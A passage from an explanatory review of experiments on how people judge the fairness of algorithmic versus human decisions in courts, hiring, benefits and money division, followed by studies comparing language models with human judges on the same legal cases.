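This is good news for a court that wants public acceptance, but it worries Chen and colleagues. They warn of *human-washing*, the use of nominal human review to make a flawed automated process look legitimate. Suppose a county's bail algorithm wrongly recommends jail for one defendant in ten. The county could pay judges to spend twenty minutes on each recommendation and catch most of these errors, or twenty seconds and catch almost none. If the public thinks both are equally fair, the county can choose the cheaper review without losing trust, even though it leaves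 more people wrongly jailed.

Participants' ratings were understandable, because they read that a judge had reviewed the case and most people assume that judges do their job. Participants also knew whether the review was brief, which a court might not tell the public. High fairness ratings are therefore very weak evidence that a review works.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's earlier experiment gives a less gloomy picture, because its participants did reward more review. Each of them read about police predicting which parts of a city are at risk of violent crime, a school board choosing students, and an immigration officer deciding where refugees should live. A human decided alone, a machine decided alone, or the two worked together. Under light review, the decision usually rested on the algorithm alone and officials did their own analysis only sometimes. Under full review, they always did their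 own analysis as well. The average fairness ratings, out of 7, were:

| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |
| Machine with light human review | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Machine with full human review | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |

In policing, participants rated the officer and the machine almost exactly alike, so there was no gap for human review to close. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think this may reflect lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Light review scored slightly higher than either alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Full review scored clearly higher than all the other options. Averaged over all three settings, participants rated light review about the same as a human alone, which was also the result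 in the later court experiments. In school admissions, however, they rated it clearly below a human board.

The main disagreement is about whether people distinguish between a little review and a lot. The experiments' wording may explain much of this disagreement. In the court experiments, a judge reviewed the recommendation, if only briefly. Under Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's light review, officials often did no analysis of their own, so many applicants would get a decision that no person had really considered. Full review added a separate human assessment to the machine's, and participants thought this combination the most accurate of all. People may care a good deal about whether someone looks at their case and much less about how long it takes. If so, human-washing would be easiest where a reviewer can truthfully claim to have seen every file.

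A smaller experiment produced results consistent with the court results. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, showed 264 people a legal decision and varied its stated source. People rated an AI judge as significantly less fair, both in its procedure and in how it treated those involved, but they rated a human working with AI much like a human alone. If the three groups were equal, each had only 88 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference as small as the original robot court gap. It adds a little support for the idea that human involvement helps, but can't show that it closes the gap completely.

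### Differences by race

In the 2026 experiments, human review fully closed the gap among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. The Tinbergen Institute summary, however, describes a smaller initial gap among Black participants than among White participants. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that Black participants gave higher fairness ratings than others, partly because they considered the procedures more accurate.

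These findings are compatible, though they sound contradictory. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's result is about how highly people rated the procedures overall, and a group that rates everything highly could still have a gap of any size between the judge and the algorithm. A small gap can also be hard to close. To take invented numbers, suppose White participants rate a judge at 5.0 and an algorithm at 4.4, and adding a reviewer raises the algorithm to 5.0. Black liberals might rate the judge at 4.4 and the algorithm at 4.1, a gap half as large, and a reviewer might raise the algorithm only to 4.2, closing a third of the gap.

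One possible explanation is that people with less faith in judges lose less when an algorithm replaces one, and gain less when the judge comes back. This fits a traffic experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe. Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers. The high ratings from Black participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own study fit this explanation less well. But those participants were paid online workers from a sample that was 63% male, so the averages may not carry over to the public.

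A court that surveyed only overall approval would not notice if the reviewer did least to reassure the people who had the most reason to distrust the court.

### Emotional cases

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2022) measured trust instead of fairness. In the first of its two experiments, participants gave the human judge an average trust score of 6.64 and the algorithmic judge 5.71. Trust in the algorithm fell further when the case involved emotional complications, but not when it was technically complex. Across both experiments, the 1,822 participants recognised that algorithms are cheaper and faster, but were more willing to go to court if a human judge would hear the case.

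This is roughly what Castelo, Bos and Lehmann's work would predict. The robot court studies don't contradict it, although they found no clear difference between a refund case over a smudged lens and sentencing for a death in a bank robbery. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund and 0.56 for the sentence. With about 550 people per story, that difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. The effect of emotional complexity on trust was also small. Together, the studies suggest that people are probably somewhat warier of machines in emotional cases, but not that they happily accept a machine for routine cases and refuse one for everything else.

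High stakes alone don't seem to make people oppose automated decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite work by Araujo and colleagues (2020) in which participants thought automated decisions were fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe.

### Penalties that cost real money

John Smith's sentence did not affect the participants. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants could lose real money for breaking a rule themselves. Four players each received 200 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. Every point contributed was worth two points to the group but only half a point to the contributor, so, fines aside, each player earned more by keeping their points. Anyone who contributed fewer than 200 points was fined, and could choose whether the computer or a fifth player imposed the fine. The researchers then converted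 the points from one randomly chosen round into euros. In one version, a player who held back half the points would lose about €3.50 if that round was chosen.

In that version, the computer and the fifth player had to follow the same table of fines. Another version had two tables, one harsher than the other. The fifth player could choose between them, while the computer picked one at random. In a further version, players didn't know how large the fine would be.

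Rule-breakers preferred the computer when the size of the fine was uncertain and they had held back a lot of points. Self-interest can explain this, whatever they thought about fairness. A player who has kept most of the points may expect an annoyed human to pick the harsher table, whereas the computer gives an even chance of the milder one. Guilty people may sometimes like machine judges because a machine has no personal reaction to the offence, which is also why others distrust them.

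Players mostly rated fines from the computer and from the human as equally fair. But when the human could have chosen the harsher fine and picked the milder one, players thought this fairer than a mild fine from the computer. They seem to have given the human some extra credit for choosing to be merciful, a preference that Volokh's blind panel would not detect.

In a related experiment by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan on redistributing money, people accepted any result that followed some principle of fairness, even one they didn't share, but reacted very badly to results that followed none. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022) concludes that people might prefer an algorithm even for moral decisions, as long as it applies such principles consistently.

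Both experiments count against the idea that people always want a human to decide. However, a fine of a few euros is much less serious than a night in jail. The players in Locci and Massoni's game also knew that they had broken the rule, so none of them had to challenge a factual error by the computer. An innocent defendant would have to, and might choose differently.

### Imagined cases and ageing machines

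Most of the evidence still comes from people reading about a stranger's case. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want the procedure for a decision about themselves, and whether they would want it for the public. The answers hardly differed. But both questions were hypothetical, and a person who has just lost a case may care more about a missing explanation than someone paid $1.50 for an eight-minute survey. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge this risk, though they point to research in which answers to vignettes closely matched people's actual behaviour.

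Participants also read quickly, and in the first robot court experiment more than a fifth couldn't correctly recall whether John had had a hearing. Their ratings would have reduced the measured effect, so a hearing may matter more than 0.3 points to people who notice it. The stories also described the algorithm unusually favorably, because they assured participants of its quality. A real defendant would have to rely on assurances from the court or the company selling the software.

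The studies don't all measure the same attitude, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, an article in Behavioral Sciences, has participants rate the legitimacy of a judge's decision-making process from 1 to 5. Participants separately rate how much they trust AI tools in the justice system "at this stage of development". Someone could think a judge's decision legitimate but have little trust in the tool the judge used.

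The phrase "at this stage of development" also points to a limit that will matter more each year, because participants in the robot court studies answered in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They read about a machine hearing in which a computer took dictation. A reader today may picture a chatbot that asks John about the smudge, requests a better photograph and replies to his arguments. That could make a machine hearing seem more worthwhile, or it could remind readers of a chatbot that confidently told them something false. The fairness gap still appears in the experiments published in 2026, but its size in 2020 is a poor guide to its size now.

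## Experiments on automated decisions about jobs, pay and benefits

Many people have applied for jobs through software that can reject them before anyone reads the application, but few have faced an AI judge. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers, three-quarters of whom said that AI had evaluated them before. The decisions were therefore more familiar to them than John Smith's bail is to someone reading about it, though the hiring systems they judged were still imaginary.

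An applicant might want a right of appeal because it could reverse a mistake, but also because she feels that someone owes her a second look, even if the answer stays the same. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in which people thought a procedure was fairer if they could give their views, even too late to change the decision.

If applicants value procedure only for its accuracy, they would lose little if an employer with very accurate software dropped appeals, but if they also value procedure for its own sake, better software can't make up for losing them. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) similarly distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think them less able from people who simply dislike choosing them.

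### What job applicants choose

Wang and colleagues ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which participants choose between two options that differ in several ways. In one pair, System A let AI decide alone and wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, a human decided after AI suggestions, and the process wrongly rejected about 30%. Only System B gave applicants a meaningful explanation.

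One such choice reveals little, because an applicant might pick System B for the human or for the explanation. But the researchers set every feature at random and gave each participant eight choices, which produced about 30,000 descriptions of hiring systems. On average, the systems with an appeal resembled those without one in every other respect. If people chose them more often, the appeal was almost certainly the reason. The features had these effects:

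| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants the AI lets through, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A rejected applicant can get a human re-review | 15.6 |
| An applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
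| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Having a human decide mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. These are averages, so they don't show how many extra mistakes a particular applicant would accept to have a human decide. The audit mattered least, perhaps because it checks the whole system and gives a rejected applicant nothing they can use.

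To find out why people wanted appeals, Wang and colleagues looked at whether appeals became more attractive as errors became more common. If a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, appeals can help at most 10 in every 100 of them, compared with 30 in every 100 if it wrongly rejects 30%. Applicants who care only about getting a wrong rejection overturned should therefore want an appeal much more at the higher error rate.

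The effect of an appeal changed by only 0.1 percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates. Because the study could have been too weak to detect a larger change, Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change within five points of zero as negligible, and to check whether the whole margin of uncertainty fell inside that range. For appeals, it ran from −2.0 to 2.2 points. The margins for the option of a human evaluation, the explanation and the audit also fell inside the range.

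Human decision-making did not pass. Error correction predicts that its advantage over AI alone would grow with the error rate, but the advantage fell from about 29 points at error rates of 10% and 20% to 24 points at 30%. The drop wasn't statistically significant under another standard method of analysis, so it would be rash to conclude that people want humans less when systems make more errors.

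This is good evidence against the idea that applicants value appeals only as a way to correct errors, but weaker evidence that they value appeals for their own sake. People comparing two columns of features may count the attractive ones without working out that an appeal is more useful when errors are common. Nearly all participants noticed that the error rate varied, but noticing it is easier than combining it with the other features. Wang and colleagues also suggest that applicants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes. Since even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, participants never had to say whether they would still want an appeal against a system that made no errors.

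Error correction alone also can't easily explain the preference for a human. When AI screens applicants first, the human never sees the people it rejects and so can't correct those decisions. Yet participants liked this arrangement only three points less than one in which the human sees everyone, and the difference stayed about the same as errors rose. They may value a human decision for other reasons, or they may not have realised from the short label that the human would never see some applicants. An employer could exploit either possibility by advertising that "a human makes the final decision" while software rejects most applicants before a human sees them.

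Discontent with AI in hiring wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of applications, because people who need work may apply anyway. On a five-point scale, participants averaged 3.24 for their intention to apply to employers that use it, but only 2.85 for whether those employers had the right to decide this way.

### Numbers without context

Many objections to automated evaluation are about what the software leaves out. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, use the term *algorithmic reductionism* for the perception that an algorithm reduces people's qualities to numbers (*quantification*) and ignores their circumstances (*decontextualisation*).

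Suppose a call-centre worker patiently spends forty minutes helping a widow get into her late husband's account. Software that marks the worker down for a long call measures how long it took but doesn't record why. The courier's late mark had the same flaw, because the app had no field for reporting that the kitchen was slow.

Newman and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People thought a decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a human made the identical decision. According to a summary of the results, seeing algorithms as reductionist helped explain the difference, and employees also reported less commitment to the organisation when an algorithm made the decision. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself, as with beliefs about accuracy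 in the robot court studies.

Newman and colleagues argue that people object to reductionism partly because they assume an algorithm that ignores context uses less accurate information. If accuracy is the worker's only complaint, the call centre could address it by recording the reason for each long call. But she might still resent having her kindness scored, however complete the record. Comparing identical decisions by humans and algorithms doesn't separate concerns about accuracy from objections to the scoring itself.

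An older experiment shows how much the task can matter. In September 2016, Lee showed each of 228 Americans one of four workplace decisions, made by either a manager or an algorithm (*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, 2018). Assigning factory maintenance and calling in café staff needed what Lee called mechanical skills, while hiring engineers and evaluating call-centre workers needed human skills.

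Participants rated the algorithm much less fair than the manager for the human-skill tasks. On a seven-point scale, the manager scored 5.78 for hiring and the algorithm 4.20; for evaluating calls, the manager scored 6.11 and the algorithm 3.39. Lee had predicted the reverse, expecting people to welcome a decision-maker that had no favourites. Participants doubted that software could recognise a good candidate whose CV lacked the right keywords, or judge a tone of voice. They tended to trust the manager because making such decisions was the manager's job.

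Lee found no significant difference for the mechanical tasks. For assigning maintenance, the manager scored 6.21 and the algorithm 5.90. For scheduling, they scored 3.96 and 3.61. But fewer than thirty people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a gap of half a point, which is about the size found in the robot court studies. Context also came up in the café story, although the task was meant to be mechanical. Participants objected to the worker getting only a few hours' notice, whether it came from the manager or the algorithm, but one added that the algorithm wouldn't know how far he had to travel or what plans he had made.

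Lee's main result is somewhat circular. A pilot group of 21 people had said which tasks they thought humans or algorithms would do better, and the algorithm later seemed unfair in the tasks where they favoured humans. So the experiment mostly shows that people dislike being judged by something they think is bad at judging. The division between tasks may also be out of date, because software in 2016 was far worse at handling conversation than today's language models.

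Doubts about competence probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues told applicants how often each system wrongly rejected qualified people, and applicants still strongly preferred a human decision. This isn't a replication of Lee's study, but it supports her finding about hiring with a much larger and more recent sample. Fang and colleagues (2025) replicated a related study of explanations in automated decision-making. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replication studies, reports mixed results. Explanations increased trust, as in the original study, but accessibility also mattered, which it hadn't before.

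### Two unwelcome decisions

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested reactions to decisions that hurt the person involved. The researchers, working for RAND, an American research organisation, showed two stories to 5,000 people chosen to resemble the US population. In one, a well-qualified applicant sends in a CV, completes a video interview and doesn't get the job. In the other, a state agency suspects an unemployed worker of fraud and refuses benefits the worker is entitled to. For each story separately, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read that either humans or an AI algorithm had made the decision.

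In the hiring story, 65.3% thought the process unfair when an algorithm made the decision, against 23.4% when human recruiters did. In the benefits story, the figures were 70.0% for the algorithm and 41.5% for humans. The hiring result is especially striking because nothing in the story shows that anyone made a mistake, and good candidates often lose out to other good candidates.

Part of the gap in the benefits story came from the order of the stories, because people who had already read about an algorithm rejecting the job applicant judged the benefits algorithm more harshly. Among those who had first read about human recruiters, the gap was about 25 points instead of 28. The wording may also have contributed, because in one version "the AI algorithm" flagged the claim, while in the other the agency's "application review process" did, which gave readers no particular official to blame.

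Even so, people judged the algorithm much more harshly in the benefits story, although comparing a claimant's answers with an employer's records is fairly mechanical work. This suggests that people's objections to machines aren't limited to tasks that need human skills.

Treyger and colleagues asked people whether the decision process might be inaccurate, lack transparency or be biased. Of those who read about the hiring algorithm, 79.8% agreed that it might not identify the best candidates, compared with 59.8% for human recruiters. In the benefits story, 72.4% thought the algorithm's process might make too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56.1% for the officials. People also more often thought the algorithm's process lacked transparency, by 9 points in hiring and 14 in benefits. The gap on bias was only 3 points in each story. More than half thought each hiring process might be biased,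 so people did worry about bias, but that worry explains little of why they judged the algorithm more harshly.

Non-Hispanic white respondents penalised the algorithm more than other respondents did, by 45 points compared with 37 in hiring and 31 compared with 25 in benefits. Black participants in the court experiments also showed a smaller initial gap, and lower trust in human officials may again partly explain the difference.

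### Readiness to challenge a decision

Treyger and colleagues found little sign that a machine's decision discourages people from complaining, as it might if they can't see whom to complain about. They asked participants to imagine themselves in the story, then reported the answers of those who had called the process unfair. In the benefits story, 87.2% of this group said they would probably file a complaint or appeal against the algorithm's decision, compared with 79.8% for the human decision. They were also more willing to join a class action over the algorithm's decision (61.1% compared with 55.8%). The difference in willingness to bring their own lawsuit was not statistically significant.

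In hiring, more than half of respondents said they would probably do nothing, whether an algorithm or recruiters had made the decision. The only clear difference was in willingness to join a class action, which was 48.0% against the algorithm and 41.7% against the recruiters. A lost job offer is harder to contest than a refused entitlement because nobody is entitled to the job.

These percentages understate the difference the algorithm makes, because many more people thought its process unfair in the first place. About 61% of everyone who read about the benefits algorithm called it unfair and said they would probably complain, compared with about 33% of those who read about human officials. This comparison is also more reliable because it includes everyone in the randomly assigned groups, whereas people who object to a human process may differ in temperament from the larger number who object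 to an algorithm.

Treyger and colleagues found that people said they were willing to object, but ticking a box marked "likely" is much easier than filing an appeal, which takes time, papers and often some knowledge of why the claim failed. This willingness would help hold agencies to account only if claimants had a workable way to object.

### Choosing an algorithm to divide money

The best evidence against a general preference for humans comes from people who chose an algorithm to divide their own earnings. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, recruited 212 people, nearly all of them students, for an online experiment. Players earned tokens from a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid and solving a puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent respectively. The researchers then paired players and asked whether an algorithm or an uninvolved person, told only to make a fair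 decision, should redistribute each pair's tokens. Each player did this six times, and one randomly chosen round determined the payment.

Players picked the algorithm 63% of the time, and fear of human bias doesn't seem to have been the reason. In some sessions, the decision-maker could see which of two paintings each player liked, and might have favoured people with the same taste. Players in those sessions picked the algorithm almost exactly as often as in the others. But a shared taste in paintings is a very mild source of bias, so a worker who fears a racist manager might react differently.

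The result seems to clash with RAND's, which may be partly because players knew where the algorithm's standard of fairness came from. Chugunova and Luhan told them that it would apply what several hundred survey participants considered fair, though not the exact rule. Players could reasonably have preferred the views of hundreds of people to those of one stranger. RAND's algorithms had instead learned from successful employees or past fraud cases, which gave readers no assurance that anyone had asked what was fair.

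Real money may have mattered too, because players who chose a human on principle might have earned less, whereas readers judging RAND's algorithm had no money at stake. But players didn't know which option would pay better, and whether they stood to lose tokens under common ideas of fairness didn't predict their choices. Those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human, perhaps because they hoped a person would recognise that they deserved more.

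Chugunova and Luhan did not vary the fairness standard or the use of real payments, so both explanations are guesses. Another possibility is that the game had no circumstances for software to leave out. Each player's case consisted of three token counts, and the human decision-maker saw only those counts too. Someone who objects to software that ignores a slow kitchen or a grieving customer might still be happy to let it divide tokens.

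The players' ratings afterwards were less favourable to the algorithm. After allowing for the result, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's on a seven-point scale. In a wider analysis that included people who could not choose their decision-maker, the difference was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

Consistency mattered much more. A decision that followed no recognised principle of fairness scored 1.38 points lower, whether a human or the algorithm made it. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time, compared with 3% for humans, because it handled each kind of token separately. It could let a player keep the winnings from a coin toss but make them share what they had earned by effort, which is hard to defend under any theory of fairness. A better algorithm could avoid that, so players of this game might still prefer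 an algorithm after experiencing its decisions.

The experiments support some reasons for objecting to automated decisions much better than others:

| Possible reason | Test | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals matter only because they correct errors | Wang and colleagues varied appeals and error rates independently | Good evidence against "only", but weak evidence about what else matters |
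| Applicants want a human to decide | Wang and colleagues varied who decided and stated the error rate | Strong for stated choices, untested for real applications |
| Algorithms ignore context | Newman and colleagues compared identical decisions by humans and algorithms | Strong for lower fairness ratings, moderate for context as the cause |
| Some tasks need human skills | Lee compared four workplace tasks | Suggestive, from a small study in 2016 |
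| Algorithms seem inaccurate or opaque | Treyger and colleagues varied who decided in two stories | Strong for lower fairness ratings, moderate for these causes |
| A human might be biased | Chugunova and Luhan showed some decision-makers the players' taste in paintings | No effect, but only a mild source of bias |
| A fairness standard or real money makes algorithms acceptable | None, since both applied to all of Chugunova and Luhan's players | Plausible but untested |

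## Language models and human judges given the same cases

Many participants in these experiments expected a machine to judge badly. Researchers can test part of that expectation by giving a language model the same papers that human judges used to decide a case, and comparing the results.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at those crimes.

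Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent in a two-by-two design, which gave four versions of the case. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission or a Serb who publicly mocked the tribunal. The file also contained one of two earlier rulings, either that prosecutors needn't prove specific direction, which supported the conviction, or that they must. Neither ruling was binding, but a judge would normally give it some weight, whereas the defendant's later remorse had little or no legal bearing on the question.

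GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The differences that Posner and Saran published imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

| Defendant and precedent | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent for conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Sympathetic, precedent against | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent against | 72% | 88% | 61% |

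*Legal formalism* is the view that judges should decide cases by applying the rules and precedents, whatever they think of the result. *Legal realism* is the view that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in the case, and many realists think they should. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, like the students, because the precedent affected its decisions and the defendant's character didn't. The judges look more like realists, since they upheld 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic defendant's.

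Both labels need some qualification. GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of convictions when the precedent was against conviction, so it may have leaned towards whatever the lower court had decided. Almost all of the judges' sympathy appeared in one version of the case. They upheld the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when the precedent was on his side, which neither theory explains. Only about eight judges read each version, so chance could explain a lot of this.

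Posner and Saran also tried to get GPT-4o to decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, its opinions mentioned the man's remorse but dismissed it. When they told it to be a legal realist, it upheld the conviction every time and defended the law with policy arguments. Posner and Saran suspect that the model learned the "official story" of judging from legal texts. That's plausible, because none of the human judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a model trained on such opinions would have seen little evidence that it mattered.

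In 12 of 14 reruns with newer models, the model again came closer to the students than to the judges. GPT-4.1 accounted for both exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students but still far from them, with rates that differed from theirs by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60. Some of the newer models also responded to the defendant's character, though not always in his favour. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle cues because it had to work from summaries of the longest documents. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the details about his character were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

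### A rule and a standard

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more typical case than a war-crimes appeal, a car accident that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker is badly hurt while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would get all of it, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The crash happened in one of these states, and Parker and her friend both lived in the other. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

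Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a *rule* that courts use the law of the place where the accident happened, which takes little judgement to apply. South Dakota has a *standard* that courts use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which takes more judgement. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

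GPT-5 reached the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges reached it 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy had no clear effect on the answers of either GPT-5 or the judges.

The 52% is less damning than it sounds, because 48 of the 61 judges had the South Dakota version. Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the expected answer, compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the expected answer was the only correct one under that standard. Judges applying it are also supposed to consider where the injury and the careless driving took place, and the cases in the file leave room for exceptions. One judge listed the crash, the car rental and the hospital treatment, all in Kansas, and applied Kansas law. This is recognisably a legal argument, though a lawyer could disagree with it.

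But 14 of the 26 unexpected answers contained a mistake that discretion doesn't excuse. In each, the judge wrote that the friends lived in different states, because the driver had moved after the crash, when what matters legally is where they lived at the time of the crash. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, and might well have caught the mistake in a real case.

### Fewer errors or less judgement

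A formalist would welcome GPT-5's result. Before the human judges, Parker could receive $250,000 or $750,000 for the same injuries, depending on which judge heard her case. The formalist can add that judges who think a cap is unjust can address it openly. In 2019, after Klerman and Spamann's experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down this cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. Anyone can read that ruling and argue with it, but a judge who privately dislikes the cap and finds a reason to apply Nebraska law rejects the cap without defending that choice.

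The realist replies that lawmakers can't foresee every case, and that they write standards partly to let judges handle the ones they missed. Posner and Saran point out that apparent errors may help the law develop and keep the public willing to accept it. They also find some sign that the judges were trying to do justice. Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, although 46% would have done so if all had given the expected answers. The two Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap both invoked a public policy exception.

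The realist reading, that judges used their discretion to reach a just result, would be more convincing if they had departed from the expected answer mainly to help Parker. In South Dakota, 17 judges spared her the cap when the expected answer imposed it, and none of them mentioned the cap in their reasons. But another 9 imposed it when the expected answer would have given her full compensation, so about a third of the departures cost her $500,000.

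Posner has a different argument against the formalist. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In the war-crimes study, he and Saran argue that if GPT-4o was the better judge, then so were the students, which they find absurd. But students could be better at following a precedent on paper and much worse at running a trial or telling when a witness is lying. The argument also works only if the professionals decided this case well, which the formalist denies. It does show that following precedent is only part of what we want from a judge.

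A formalist should also take seriously a problem with GPT-5's perfect score. If South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgement, a model that gives the same answer 100 times out of 100 may be treating it as a rule. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) suggests that models sometimes do this. The researchers asked 26 models and about 250 members of the public for a legally reasonable amount in 25 situations. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but usually varied much less. For example, when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, most models answered 24.

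The models' answers were also more lenient towards governments and companies. The models allowed a median of 12 weeks before a criminal trial, compared with 6 for the public, and 12 months for a clause that stops a former employee from working for competitors, compared with 6. The largest gap was over detaining an immigrant before deportation, where people allowed 10 days and the models 90. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for carrying out a removal order, so the models' answers may reflect that rule rather than a tendency to favour the government, though the effect on the detainee would be the same. However, Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without any reasoning, and a model required to justify its answer might do better.

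### When the choice of model decides the case

An employer or court that buys a model needs to know whether another one would have decided differently. In the car-accident case, the answer was often yes:

| Model | Expected answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

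GPT-4.1 scored about the same on average as the judges, but for a very different reason, which a court that looked only at the average would miss. It always applied the law of the state where the friends lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

The strongest models in the table agree, and newer models have already surpassed all of those listed. This could reassure a buyer, who can avoid the weak models, but better models agree only where the law has an answer. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, 2025), capable models disagreed almost completely over a question on which legal philosophers also disagree.

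Suppose a carpenter has promised a table to one customer, and a second customer offers $3,000 more for it. If $2,000 would fully compensate the first customer, the carpenter can break the contract, pay the compensation and still be $1,000 better off. Lawyers call this *efficient breach*. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberately breaking a promise also violates the other person's autonomy, and that money alone can't put that right.

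Rizner and Krzus put choices of this kind to five AI systems and collected 158,388 recommendations. With no special instructions, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. A difference in ability doesn't explain this, because according to Rizner's summary of the study, every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001.

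The models therefore agreed about the money but differed over whether keeping a promise matters beyond the financial consequences. Both recommendations are consistent with the law, which generally lets people break a contract and pay damages. A firm that gives all its staff GPT-5 has in effect adopted Holmes's view of contracts, probably without discussing it. Human lawyers also disagree about this, but a client who dislikes one lawyer's attitude can find another lawyer, and a large firm will usually employ lawyers with each view.

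Instructions don't reliably fix the problem. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21, while GPT-5's stayed at 100%. Rizner recommends checking important advice with several models, disclosing which ones were used, and perhaps naming a "model of record" in the contract itself. He works for a company that sells legal software, but the advice is sensible. Naming the model in advance would at least stop each side from picking whichever one favours it, though it would also give an advantage to a drafter who had tested the models first.

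These were recommendations to a client, and a model might answer differently as a judge. Some people also wouldn't call the result a philosophy, since it may come from a company's safety training, which might discourage a model from recommending anything that sounds dishonest. The source makes little difference to the client, who gets the same advice.

Later models seem to understand legal philosophies well. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that leading models can identify a judge's philosophy from past opinions about as consistently as people with legal training, and can use it to predict the judge's rulings. But a model that understands a philosophy may not be able to adopt it on request. GPT-4o predicted that the fictional judges in a famous essay by Lon Fuller would split over the war-crimes appeal, but when told to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld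 the conviction every time.

Models can also disagree about plain questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models answered 95 of 305 closed questions correctly, but they disagreed on 205. Some of those disagreements may involve a single weak model. Others depended on rulings too recent for the models to have learned about, a problem a court could partly fix by supplying the cases.

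### Tidy files and hard cases

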